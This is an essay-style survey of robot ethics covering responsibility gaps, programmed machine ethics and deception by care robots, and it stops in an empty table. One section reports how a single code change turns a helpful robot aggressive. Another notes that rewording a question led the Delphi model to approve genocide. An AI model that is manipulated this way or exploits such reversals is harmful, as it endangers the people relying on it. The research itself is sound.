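Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit. Psychologists have found that people will punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they punish in proportion to the offender's blame, with little regard for deterrence. As robots take over more activities, they will cause more of the harm, even if each robot is safer than the person it replaces. But robots do not deserve punishment, and their makers seldom will. Danaher holds that retributive blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. Large teams build sophisticated robots, so even where some blame is due, each member's share may be far too small to match the harm.

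Someone who believes in retribution could reply that there is no gap, because no one who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this, but the gap he means is between the punishment people want and the punishment they can justly have. The danger is that they will settle for a scapegoat.

People might also settle for blaming the robot. In the British comedy *Fawlty Towers*, a hotel owner thrashes his broken-down car with a branch, and people may come to treat robots the same way. Designers could encourage this by making robots look more human. Danaher points out that companies would have a reason to do so if they might otherwise be legitimate targets of blame. He is more sympathetic to treating a company's senior managers like military commanders, who answer for what their troops do. The managers would know the rule in advance and have a reason to be careful, though he warns that such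 doctrines can clash with people's intuitions.

Danaher largely accepts Matthias's view of makers and control, but he does not think that every gap urgently needs filling. He would tell the child's parents that their anger is natural but that they should be careful where they direct it. Oddly, his high bar for retributive blame makes the retribution gap wider in one respect than the gap Matthias described. If an engineer was careless about the dog's top speed, but not grossly so, the parents' wish to see someone punished would go unmet even though somebody was at fault.

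In 2022, Danaher went further and argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because a machine can spare people the burden of a tragic choice. That may comfort a doctor who must decide which of two patients gets the only ventilator, but it offers little to the parents of the injured child, because the dog did not spare anyone a hard choice.

### Four gaps, and a different idea of control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has treated several problems as one. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken, and the robot dog can illustrate each. Their term "moral accountability" is close in meaning to answerability.

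| Gap | What goes wrong | In the case of the robot dog |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | People involved in a harm have legitimate excuses, so nobody is open to blame | No engineer could foresee the gallop, and the parents followed the instructions |
| Moral accountability | People cannot explain to one another what they did and why | The engineers cannot tell the parents why the dog was running |
| Public accountability | Citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies | A safety agency approved the toy on the strength of tests that it cannot explain |
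| Active responsibility | People do not see, or cannot or will not carry out, their duty to prevent harm | The designers thought of battery life as their job and child safety as somebody else's |

Learning causes only part of this problem. Large bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before computers did, because many people each contribute a little to the result. Secrecy also contributes, since a company may understand its product but decline to explain it.

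No single remedy will therefore be enough. Engineers could make the dog's software easier to interpret, but if only a few experts can work out what happened, and only months later, nobody could have prevented it. A full explanation is also not always necessary for someone to be responsible. A military commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable can be culpable for the civilians it kills because of that knowledge. Compulsory compensation would help the family but would not address the other three gaps, and a rich company might simply pay and carry on as before.

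Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour what is called meaningful human control. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it precisely in 2018. In the everyday sense, someone controls a machine when its movements reliably follow from theirs, but meaningful human control depends on two conditions that apply to the machine together with the people and organisations around it.

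The tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The reasons need not be written into the machine, because the people in the system can respond to them. The robot dog tracked its makers' wish for a longer battery life. It did not track the parents' much weightier reason for wanting it to slow down near their son, and the system had nothing else that did, such as a speed limit or a warning to keep small children out of the room.

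The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system to know enough about what it can and cannot do. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour, and be capable of living up to that role. In the flat, these qualities were split between the parents and the designers. The parents thought about the child all the time but did not understand the machine. The designers did, but perhaps gave no thought to the child.

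Under the theory of meaningful human control, people can control a machine without being able to predict what it will do. A self-driving car on a dedicated lane, for example, can be under such control with nobody supervising it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt whether people can have this control over systems that can reprogram themselves in ways not shown to track human reasons, and a robot dog that can invent a gallop may be one of these. If so, they would tell the parents that the company should not have sold it in that form.

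This theory is more useful for designing robots than for deciding whom to blame when one has been built badly. If the tracing condition failed, no one had both the knowledge and the moral capacity it requires, and that would excuse everyone. Under the theory, people could then be blamed only for not having arranged things better, and only if they had a duty to do so and could have known it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally tolerable.

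### Control at the time and control beforehand

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disputes the link between responsibility and control. In its example, a woman who knows that she has epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car when it hit him, but the chapter holds her responsible because she helped cause the injury, weighed up the decision for herself and knew the risk. It argues that these three conditions are enough for responsibility, even if she could not control what happened after her decision.

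For autonomous machines, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* identifies the user as the most obvious culprit. The owner of a self-driving car does not know whether it will hit anyone, but knows that cars hit cyclists and has a duty to consider such risks before using it. By the same reasoning, the parents of the injured child would be responsible for letting a running machine loose around him. But the reasoning may not support blaming them, because they had bought a walking toy and had no warning comparable to the driver's knowledge of her diagnosis. The chapter also allows for a gap in responsibility where the consequences are unforeseeable, and the company was in a much better position than the family to foresee what a robot dog with an adjustable gait might do.

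The example is also compatible with the premise that responsibility needs control, if control at an earlier time counts. The driver lacked control during the seizure, but she had it when she chose to drive. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, describe such cases as indirect control. A drunk may be unable to avoid doing harm and still be to blame for it, because he could have prevented it while he was sober.

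Even if there were a responsibility gap, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* doubts that it would be a moral disaster. If the purpose of blame is to stop a harm from happening again, a programmer may be able to do that by changing the software. If the purpose is to affirm the victim's worth, there are other ways to do it, and the chapter suggests that a funeral is one. In the case of the injured child, the company might update the software and visit the child. The point about prevention is sound, but it depends on someone writing the update, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can systematically avoid blame have less incentive to do so.

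In 2025, Gong proposed narrowing the search for a culprit by assigning responsibility to those who gave up control for their own benefit. This too bases responsibility on an earlier decision instead of control at the time of the accident. The company is the first candidate, since the robot dog's ability to teach itself to walk better helps sell it. The parents also benefited, even if they gained only an hour's peace, so the proposal needs a way to weigh one benefit against another.

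Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to drop the idea of a responsibility gap. They define one as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. They think no real case fits this definition. In some cases the harm was an accident, so blame is not fitting. In others a human is indirectly to blame, and philosophers stopped looking too soon.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the control gap deserves attention instead. An agent has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. The robot dog has causal control over its legs, but it gives no moral weight to a child in its way when it chooses its speed. A control gap is the difference between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. Such gaps put people at risk, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose a duty to close them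 until the risk is morally acceptable. People can do this by giving the machine moral agency, by putting it under meaningful human control, by safety engineering or by social control. For the robot dog, a padded nose and a speed limit might be enough.

One advantage of this change of subject is that the control gap existed when the dog left the factory, so it could be found before anyone was injured. The change also weakens the premise about prediction. The company could not have known that the dog would gallop, but it knew that it was selling a machine that moves and has no moral sense, and that was enough to give somebody the duty to make it safe. The answer to the parents would be that the injury was either an accident or the indirect fault of whoever neglected that duty. Which of the two it was depends on how much risk is acceptable in a toy, as does Simpson and Müller's tolerance level.

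### Answering without being to blame

Kiener concludes in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that too many people are responsible when AI does harm, which is the opposite of Matthias's conclusion. He uses "responsible" in Duff's sense of answerable. In his view, causing a harm and having an obligation to guard against that type of harm is enough to make a person answerable for it, even if they were not careless.

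Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over and kills a child through bad luck, although he was paying attention and his brakes worked. People would be appalled if he shrugged off the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, and Kiener takes this reaction as evidence that the driver owes the parents something. They may demand that he acknowledge his part in the death, say what happened from his point of view and assure them that he took care. His answer can be simply that he did his best and failed. The same facts would not mean the same coming from an eyewitness.

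To explain why the driver owes this, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner. A father who has good reason to take his children to the beach today but fails to do so still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, the driver's obligation to protect pedestrians does not end when he hits one. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what people expect from the driver, not as a conclusive argument. The philosopher David Shoemaker, by contrast, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, so the lorry driver is not answerable for the death.

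If a self-driving lorry kills the child instead, Kiener looks for people who meet the same condition. He considers the engineers who wrote the control software, the team that tested it, the staff who checked that it complied with regulations, the designers of the dashboard alerts and the person using the lorry. A similar group of people is involved with the robot dog. The injured child's parents could demand an answer from each of them, and would also owe their son an answer themselves.

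Kiener rejects the first premise of Matthias's argument, but only for answerability. He leaves open that nobody is to blame. A defender of the responsibility gap could object, with some justification, that he has changed the subject. But Matthias himself begins by saying that a responsible person is either one who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs or one who is open to reactions such as resentment, and then treats lack of control as ruling out both. Kiener's position is attractive for the family because they can insist on an answer without having to prove that anyone did wrong, and they may need the answer to find out whether anyone did. But if thirty employees each explain a small part of the design, the family may learn little, and Kiener agrees that having so many answerable people is hard to deal with in practice.

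### Groups of people and machines

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes a true responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible, from the "problem of many hands", where several people are to blame and the difficulty is finding out who and how much. Its example of many hands is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the ferry's design had faults.

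The harder case is a group in which every member has a good excuse. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks report an argument by the philosopher David Copp, who finds it implausible that nobody is to blame for an organisation's wrongdoing merely because each of its members is excused. He concludes that the organisation must itself be a moral agent. The child's parents could then blame the toy company itself, even if each of its employees acted reasonably. The same argument does not apply to the dog, which cannot take moral reasons into account as a company can through its members and procedures. Blaming the company would not satisfy everyone, however. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis the public wanted individual bankers punished and was not content with fines for their banks.

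Whether a gap must arise in a group can also be treated as a question of logic, and the answer then depends heavily on how one defines responsibility. Suppose that the dog would have missed the child only if the company had limited its speed and the parents had also closed a gate. Neither did so, and suppose for now that neither had any other option. On one definition, someone is responsible if they could have prevented the harm by acting differently while everyone else acted as they did. Nobody is then responsible, because neither the speed limit nor the gate would have been enough alone. This gap would arise even if the dog could not learn.

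A different definition of responsibility removes this problem. Under this definition, someone is responsible if they left out a precaution they owed to others, and that precaution was part of a combination that would have prevented the harm. If the company and the parents each owed the precaution they left out, then both are responsible, given the same facts about the accident.

The result also depends on which options are counted. If the parents could have left the dog switched off, they could have prevented the accident on their own, and even the stricter definition makes them responsible. By the same reasoning, any owner would be responsible for any harm done by a robot with an off switch. That is too harsh, and the natural remedy is to require also that the person knew, or should have known, that the harm was likely. With this requirement, the parents may again not be responsible, and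 the argument again depends on Matthias's premise about prediction.

Any proof that groups of people and machines must have responsibility gaps, or that they need not, therefore depends on what it assumes about options, knowledge and duties. Under the stricter definition, a company can rule out gaps by ensuring that, for every kind of harm the robot might do, one person could stop it alone. For instance, it could give an employee a remote switch for every dog it sells. But the switch is useless to someone who cannot see the child or has only half a second to react, and blaming that employee for the injury would be as unfair as blaming Sparrow's officer.

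## Attempts to program moral rules into robots, from 2005

The 2006 roadmap left out the robot's own ethics, but other researchers had already started work on the subject. In 2005 AAAI, an association of AI researchers, held a symposium on machine ethics. Within ten years, three groups had designed machines that chose their actions partly on moral grounds.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

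The field still uses the classification of machines in Moor's *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006). An "ethical-impact agent" is any machine whose actions help or harm people. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor's later restatement, gives the examples of a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of child riders. An "implicit ethical agent" has safety or honesty built into its design. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right amount, but nothing inside it represents honesty. An "explicit ethical agent" holds general moral principles, applies them to its situation and works out what to do when they conflict. A "full ethical agent" can do this too, and has consciousness, free will and mental states that are about things, as a normal adult does.

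Moor recommended aiming for explicit agents, since full agents might never exist and implicit ones were too modest a goal. In practice, implicit and explicit agents are hard to tell apart. A pillbox that beeps at nine every morning is an implicit agent at most. It is harder to classify a robot that works out whether to beep again when the patient ignores the first beep.

### Ranking duties by example

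The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built a robot that decides what to do when a patient refuses a medicine that is due. It can accept the refusal, remind the patient later or tell a doctor. As the Andersons explain in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the robot has three duties to balance: to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the autonomy (the right to choose) of the patient, whom they assume to be a competent adult. Philosophers call these prima facie duties, meaning that each is binding unless a weightier one overrides it. The philosopher W. D. Ross, who developed the idea, gave no formula for deciding which duty takes priority, so the Andersons used a computer to look for one.

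Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, start from cases on which ethicists agree. They score each possible action on each duty, using a positive number if the action satisfies the duty and a negative number if it violates it. Suppose missing a dose would do a patient some harm. Telling the doctor scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, while keeping quiet scores −1 and +1. The ethicists say the robot should tell the doctor, so the program subtracts the scores for keeping quiet from those for telling the doctor and stores the result, (2, −2).

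From a set of such cases, a learning program finds the most general rule that fits them all. Let ΔH, ΔB and ΔA be how much better telling the doctor scores than keeping quiet on preventing harm, on benefit and on autonomy. The learned rule prefers telling the doctor if

ΔH ≥ 1, or ΔB ≥ 3, or (ΔH ≥ −1 and ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1).

If the patient refuses a vitamin, for example, skipping it does no harm, so ΔH = 0. Telling the doctor would override a clear refusal, so ΔA = −2 and the part in brackets fails. The decision then depends only on the benefit. If ΔB is 2, the robot leaves the patient alone, and if it is 3, the robot tells the doctor.

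Read literally, the part in brackets makes telling the doctor preferable even when doing so is slightly worse in terms of harm, benefit and autonomy. Such a case is unlikely to arise with medicines, but it shows that the rule is guaranteed to match the ethicists' judgments only on the cases used to derive it.

The Andersons put an early version of the principle into Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid from the French company Aldebaran. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to occur, and the greatest good that taking it could do and how long that benefit would take to be lost. The scores change as time passes. Nao reminds the patient once the principle ranks reminding above not reminding, and emails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. The learning ends before Nao starts work,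 so it will not surprise its makers the way Matthias's galloping robot dog did.

A later version, described in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), scores six actions on seven duties and picks the highest-ranked one. The actions include recharging, looking for tasks and warning a patient who has stayed still too long. In one example, a reminder is due, and reminding is the only action that scores above zero for honouring commitments. The robot gives the reminder, even though it loses a point for keeping its battery ready.

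The robot can justify its actions by citing the part of the rule that applied and the cases behind it. To test the rule, Anderson and Anderson compare the machine's choices with an ethicist's in the same dilemmas, in what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Moor would rather judge a robot by the reasons it gives, because people often disagree about the right answer. The Andersons avoid much of that disagreement by saying that a machine should not act alone where ethicists are divided. But people still supply all the numbers, including how much harm a missed dose would do. The robot also treats every patient as competent to refuse, although competence may be the hardest thing to judge in a care home.

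### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked on armed robots, which he hoped would commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do. In a 2009 technical report, he, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described his "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the weapon and the software that proposes attacks.

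When the robot proposes to fire, the governor collects sensor and mission data about the target and its surroundings. It blocks any attack that would break one of a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war. The attack must also fall under at least one obligation, an instruction in the mission's rules of engagement to use force against that kind of target. If the proposal passes both checks, the governor compares weapons and aiming points to find the combination that would do the job with the least harm to civilians and protected buildings. It still blocks the attack if that harm would be out of proportion to the target's military importance.

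In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan describe a companion module called the "ethical adaptor", which changes the constraints based on the effects of earlier attacks. It can only tighten them, so the robot can only become more cautious in the field.

Arkin tested the programming in simulated combat. New Scientist reported that the simulated drones could hold their fire, or try to limit casualties, when fighting near a school or hospital. Arkin thought war might be one of the easier places to start, because treaties already contain the rules. However, a robot following those rules would still have to recognise a school from camera images. A governor would stop Sparrow's aircraft from bombing soldiers who are trying to surrender if it recognised the surrender, but not if it mistook the surrender for an advance. A person also has to decide beforehand how many civilian deaths are acceptable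 for a given target, and the governor then applies that figure.

The governor can stop a robot from doing wrong but does not prompt it to help anyone. Anderson and Anderson see this as an important difference from their own method, which ranks all the available actions and may therefore lead a robot to help someone.

### A robot that simulates the consequences

Alan Winfield's change of mind about ethical robots led to an experiment at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a robot a "consequence engine", a simulator that models the robot, its surroundings and anybody nearby. Before acting, the robot simulates each of its options and gives each outcome a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

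In their example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground that only the robot has noticed.

| Robot's option | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an option that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the option least dangerous to the person. In this case it moves ahead and to the right, causing a low-speed collision. Winfield and colleagues note that this rule closely matches Asimov's First Law, though they do not suggest that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

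They tested the idea with small wheeled robots called e-pucks and a virtual hole 60 cm square. Every half second, a laptop linked to one robot, the rescuer, simulated the next ten seconds for about 30 possible moves. When it was alone, the rescuer steered round the hole every time. The team then added a second e-puck to stand in for a person. It could not detect the hole and drove straight at it. In every run, the rescuer cut across the stand-in's path, and the stand-in swerved to avoid a collision and missed the hole.

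When two stand-ins headed for the hole from the same distance, the rescuer often failed. It saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. Gizmodo, quoting New Scientist, reports that both were lost in 14 runs, which leaves 16 in which the rescuer saved one and 3 in which it saved both.

The simulator rated the two stand-ins equally, so the robot tried to reach both at once and arrived too late for either. It started each round of simulation afresh, with no record of which one it had been heading for. Press reports wrongly described the robot as fretting over its decision. When it did save one, small differences in starting position or timing had usually broken the tie.

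Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but decided that such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. This is right if one stand-in represents a child and the other an adult. But hardly anyone would object to saving one person at random instead of losing both, and if the robot had chosen at random and stuck to its choice, it would have avoided most of the dithering without favouring anybody. Formosa and Ryan report a different criticism by Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, who argued in 2017 that the robot needed to be more capable, not more ethical. A faster robot might have saved both, but any robot will meet emergencies it is too slow for.

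Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* explains that the design is consequentialist because a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. The estimates in Bristol were crude because the simulator assumed that a stand-in would keep going in a straight line. An overhead tracking system gave the robot everyone's position.

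In 2015 Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield applied model checking to a consequence engine. In model checking, a program goes through every state that a piece of decision logic can reach and checks whether any of them breaks a stated requirement. For a buyer who wants more than a series of successful trials, this can establish that the robot will always choose the option it predicts to be least harmful to people, but not that its predictions are correct. The decision logic must also be compact enough to write down and check.

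### Turning a helpful robot into a harmful one

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), a robot helped a person play a version of the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup. One Nao robot was the helper and another stood in for the person. The arena floor had two buttons, and only the helper knew which was correct. About once a second, the helper predicted where the person was heading and considered five options: going to either button, pointing to either button, or doing nothing. It assumed that the person would follow its advice.

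The preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), gives the formula by which the helper scored each predicted outcome, for the person and for itself:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres between the player's final position and the wrong button. A player who ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one who ends up a metre away scores almost 1. A single line of code then settled whose score counted:

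- The helpful robot maximised the person's score. It waved the person away from the wrong button and otherwise did nothing.
- The competitive robot maximised its own score. It went to the correct button itself and blocked the person's way.
- The aggressive robot maximised the person's score with a minus sign in front. If the person was heading for the correct button, it pointed to the wrong one, though it gained nothing by this.

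Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", since a robot needs the same knowledge of people to help them as to harm them. In their 2016 preprint, they still described ethical robots as a pragmatic solution to some technical problems and called for laws against misuse. In 2018, they seriously doubted whether anyone should put ethical decision-making into driverless cars or other robots on which lives depend. A manufacturer might secretly program a robot to exploit its customers, an owner might choose the wrong settings, or a hacker might take over a whole fleet.

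Ordinary safety features also depend on predicting where people will go, so a hacker could still make a car without an ethics module dangerous. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that it is much harder to turn such a car into a weapon, whereas explicit ethics concentrates a robot's behaviour in a few rules that an attacker can reverse. Their reply is convincing for the Nao, whose behaviour depends entirely on one number. It is less convincing for a system like Arkin's, which has a long list of constraints, although an attacker might simply switch the list off. Vanderelst and Winfield also consider having a robot confirm its rules with a secure server and run without them if the check fails, but without its rules the robot in Bristol would have let people fall into the hole.

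### From written rules to learned judgment

Other researchers doubted early on that anyone needed to write the rules. *Robot Be Good* mentions two proposals. In 2005 Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki suggested searching the web for what people had considered acceptable in the past and answering new questions statistically. In 2006 Marcello Guarini suggested training neural networks on settled cases.

Researchers led by Liwei Jiang at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle combined both ideas on a much larger scale in Delphi, which they put online in October 2021. They took a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and trained it further on about 1.7 million moral judgments people had made about short descriptions of everyday situations. Delphi has no body, so it is not a robot, but it could handle exceptions nobody had listed. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing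 a bear to save one's child as okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save one's child as wrong.

Users soon found that a question's wording could mislead Delphi. For example, it approved of genocide if the question added that this would make everybody happy. Critics also objected that Delphi had learned what a particular group, largely American crowd workers, thought and presented it as what one ought to do. The researchers described Delphi as an experiment and warned against relying on it for advice. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

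The change from rules to examples also changed where designers make moral choices. Arkin had to decide which prohibitions to encode, while Delphi's makers had to decide whose judgments to collect and how to handle disagreement. Anyone looking for the Delphi team's choices has to examine the training data.

### Can anyone write morality down?

John McDowell argued in 1979 that any moral code, however carefully written, will be plainly wrong in some cases if applied mechanically, and that a good person sees this without consulting a further rule. His objection applies to every system that works from written rules. Clarke's failure to repair Asimov's laws by adding to them fits the argument well.

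The objection is strongest against a machine that is supposed to behave well everywhere. The Andersons' robot has a single job, so it meets fewer exceptions. But exceptions can come from outside the job. A patient might refuse a pill because a nurse has already given her one, or because the pharmacy has sent the wrong box. The three duties don't cover this, and the robot would keep reminding her. Moor thinks this lack of common-sense knowledge is probably the most serious objection to ethical robots, and expects them to do well enough only in a limited set of situations.

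Moor answers the objection that ethics lacks an algorithm by noting that people behave ethically without one, and he argues that a robot could have an equivalent of whatever procedure they use. Formosa and Ryan make a similar point about the board game Go. Players struggle to state exactly what makes an expert move good, yet programs have become experts. The comparison is weak in a way that van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) identify for chess in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. A game ends in a win or a loss, but a moral decision does not. Game results can therefore reveal mistakes in what a Go program was taught, whereas Delphi's answers could be tested only by whether people agreed with them.

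The objection is therefore stronger against written rules than against learned judgment, but learned judgment lacks much of what made written rules attractive. The Nao robot can cite the clause it acted on, and a model checker can examine the logic of a consequence engine. Neither is possible in the same way with a moral view spread across billions of numerical weights.

### Should anyone build moral machines?

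Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that people can stop robots from causing harm the way they do with other machines, through safe design and limits on where they are used, without giving them a conscience. For example, people put a guard over a lawn mower's blade and keep chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that more and more robots will work in hospitals and other places where moral questions arise, but deny that the robots must therefore reason about those questions. A therapy dog visits a care home without understanding ethics, and its trainers make sure that it is safe. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, advises the human operator, who makes the decision.

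Formosa and Ryan agree that safety is enough for a toaster, but they describe three situations in which it is not enough for a robot. A robot that only avoids causing harm will not pull someone out of a river. A robot triage nurse or a self-driving car may have to weigh one person's safety against another's. Safety may also conflict with other values, as when a patient refuses medicine. In an emergency, the robot may not have time to ask a human.

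Van Wynsberghe and Robbins suggest restricting where unpredictable machines can operate. AlphaGo makes moves its designers cannot foresee, but this does no harm because it only plays Go. Robbins later proposed keeping self-driving cars in zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that everyone outside the zones would still be exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous than self-driving cars, and that even inside a zone, one car could break down in front of another.

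Part of the dispute is about what counts as a moral machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define it as one whose reasoning goes beyond safety. Formosa and Ryan include a car that swerves towards the lane with fewer pedestrians, because its designers gave it the goal of maximising happiness. That car makes a moral trade-off, but its designers settled the trade-off in advance, and it would drive the same way if they had called the rule a safety feature. The three situations show that somebody has to decide whose safety comes first, but not that the robot has to decide.

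A doctor could replace the medicine robot's learned principle with an ordinary timer that reminds the patient after an hour and calls the clinic after three, and on most days nobody would notice the difference. The principle is useful when a ward has forty patients on different drugs and nobody has worked out a schedule for every combination. The robot can also use it to explain why it called. These advantages are more like those of good software than those of a conscience.

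The two sides also disagree about how moral machines would affect the people around them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins fear that calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them, and that people who hand over their moral decisions will lose the skill of making them. They also ask what a robot should do when an elderly person wants a fourth glass of wine. Formosa and Ryan would usually have it fetch the wine, because people do not normally override one another's choices for the sake of health. They take the loss of skill seriously, but regard it as a reason to limit which decisions people hand over. They concede that a moral robot could make the problem of trust worse, since it might deceive a patient with dementia for the patient's own good.

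Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude by asking for a moratorium on selling robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. This would protect buyers from exaggerated advertising. But a company could comply by dropping the claim without changing the software, which would make it harder for customers to learn which trade-offs the robot makes.

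## Deception, attachment and privacy with robots in homes and care, from 2006

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins feared that people would think a robot cared about them if its maker called it moral. Critics of companion robots had raised the same fear years earlier about machines that nobody called moral. Some robot pets of the early 2000s, which newspapers and manufacturers recommended as company for lonely old people, acted bored or sulky when neglected.

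### The case against robot companions

*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argued that using robots in this way is unethical. Robert Sparrow also made the argument about the autonomous bomber, and Linda Sparrow was a consultant on the care of old people.

The Sparrows argue that today's robots have no feelings and so cannot love anyone. If an old woman feels loved by a robot pet, she holds a false belief, perhaps without noticing. She wants to be loved, and a mistaken belief does not give her that. The Sparrows borrow an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a machine that could give people convincing experiences of a much better life. Most people would refuse to move into it, because they want their lives to be a certain way and not only to feel that way. The Sparrows conclude that the robot harms the woman even while it makes her happy, and that whoever gives it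 to her for this purpose is manipulating her. They accept that someone might enjoy a robot without any illusions about it, but they compare this to having an interesting view from the window.

Both main steps of the argument are open to doubt. People cry at films without believing that anyone has died, so a robot might comfort someone who knows what it is. The claim about what people want is less convincing for some likely users. A man with advanced dementia who is frightened every evening may want the fear to stop more than he wants an accurate view of what stopped it.

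The Sparrows also argue that robots could reduce residents' human contact, whether or not they deceive anyone. Staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high care needs, so the Sparrows expected managers to replace staff with robots, whatever the designers intended. Even a robot vacuum cleaner could then do harm, because the person it replaces may be the only one a resident talks to that day. Telling a human cleaner where to put a chair also gives the resident a little control and contact with someone who takes her wishes seriously. The Sparrows would accept robots that help staff lift people or carry trays, provided nobody cuts staff hours as a result.

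Robert Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots in aged care*. He concedes that any pessimistic forecast about robots may turn out wrong, but argues that a future in which robots did all the caring would be bad even if they did it well and the residents were happy, because robots cannot give people respect or recognition.

### Gains and losses

Amanda and Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield were less pessimistic. Their paper *Granny and the robots* (2012) lists six concerns: less human contact, feeling like an object, loss of privacy, loss of liberty, deception that treats old people like children, and uncertainty about how much control an old person should have over a robot. But it weighs these against the failings of human care. In one case from a British parliamentary report, a man in hospital spent an hour and a half asking for a urine bottle. When his wife complained, a nurse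 told her not to worry, because the staff would have changed the sheets. A robot wheelchair he could call himself would have spared him this. The Sharkeys also suggest that some people might prefer a machine's help with washing or using the toilet.

A care robot's effect on a resident depends heavily on who controls it. A lifting robot may give her more freedom if she can decide when to get up, but may make her feel like an object if staff use it to move her without asking.

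The Sharkeys were cautious about evidence that robot pets reduce loneliness. In one study, people in long-term care benefited as much from AIBO as from a real dog, but the comparison group received no visits. Someone who sat and held their hands might have done more good than either. Novelty also wears off. The director of a Japanese care home said that residents lost interest in a talking robot called ifbot after about a month and that stuffed animals were more popular.

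They also thought the Sparrows had oversimplified deception. Old people may play along with a robot pet while knowing it is a machine, and the pet may help them by giving them something to talk about with visitors. Children still regarded two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as "sort of alive" and as possible friends after researchers showed them how the robots worked, so their attachment did not seem to depend on not understanding the machines.

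### Deception without a deceiver

Other philosophers denied that there was any deception to worry about. Sorell and Draper argued in 2017 that deception requires someone to create a false belief on purpose. Paro, a furry therapeutic robot seal, can comfort people without anyone intending them to believe it is real.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reply that deception depends on what the deceived person ends up believing. The viceroy butterfly deceives birds without intending to, by looking like an inedible species. Toy makers design dolls for children, but some people with dementia mistake a doll for a real baby and give up their own bed for it. Similarly, a robot deceives someone who comes to believe that it loves them, even if its makers only wanted to entertain.

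For the Sharkeys, whether a deception is wrong depends on its likely effects. A show robot that amuses an audience may be harmless. *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) compares such illusions to a magic show that performer and audience create together. The Sharkeys accept this comparison for people who know something about robotics, but not for small children or people with cognitive difficulties. A deception may do harm if, for example, a family visits a grandmother less because she has a robot, or a school puts a robot in charge of pupils because it seems to understand them.

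This rules out the excuse that nobody meant to mislead. But it also means the Sharkeys disagree with the Sparrows more than their shared use of "deception" suggests. If Paro calms a resident and has no bad effects, the Sharkeys have no reason to object to it, whereas the Sparrows hold that the resident's false belief is itself a harm.

### Danaher's three kinds

In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), Danaher, who had earlier described the retribution gap, sorts robotic deception by what the robot misleads people about.

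| Kind of deception | Example | Danaher's view |
|---|---|---|
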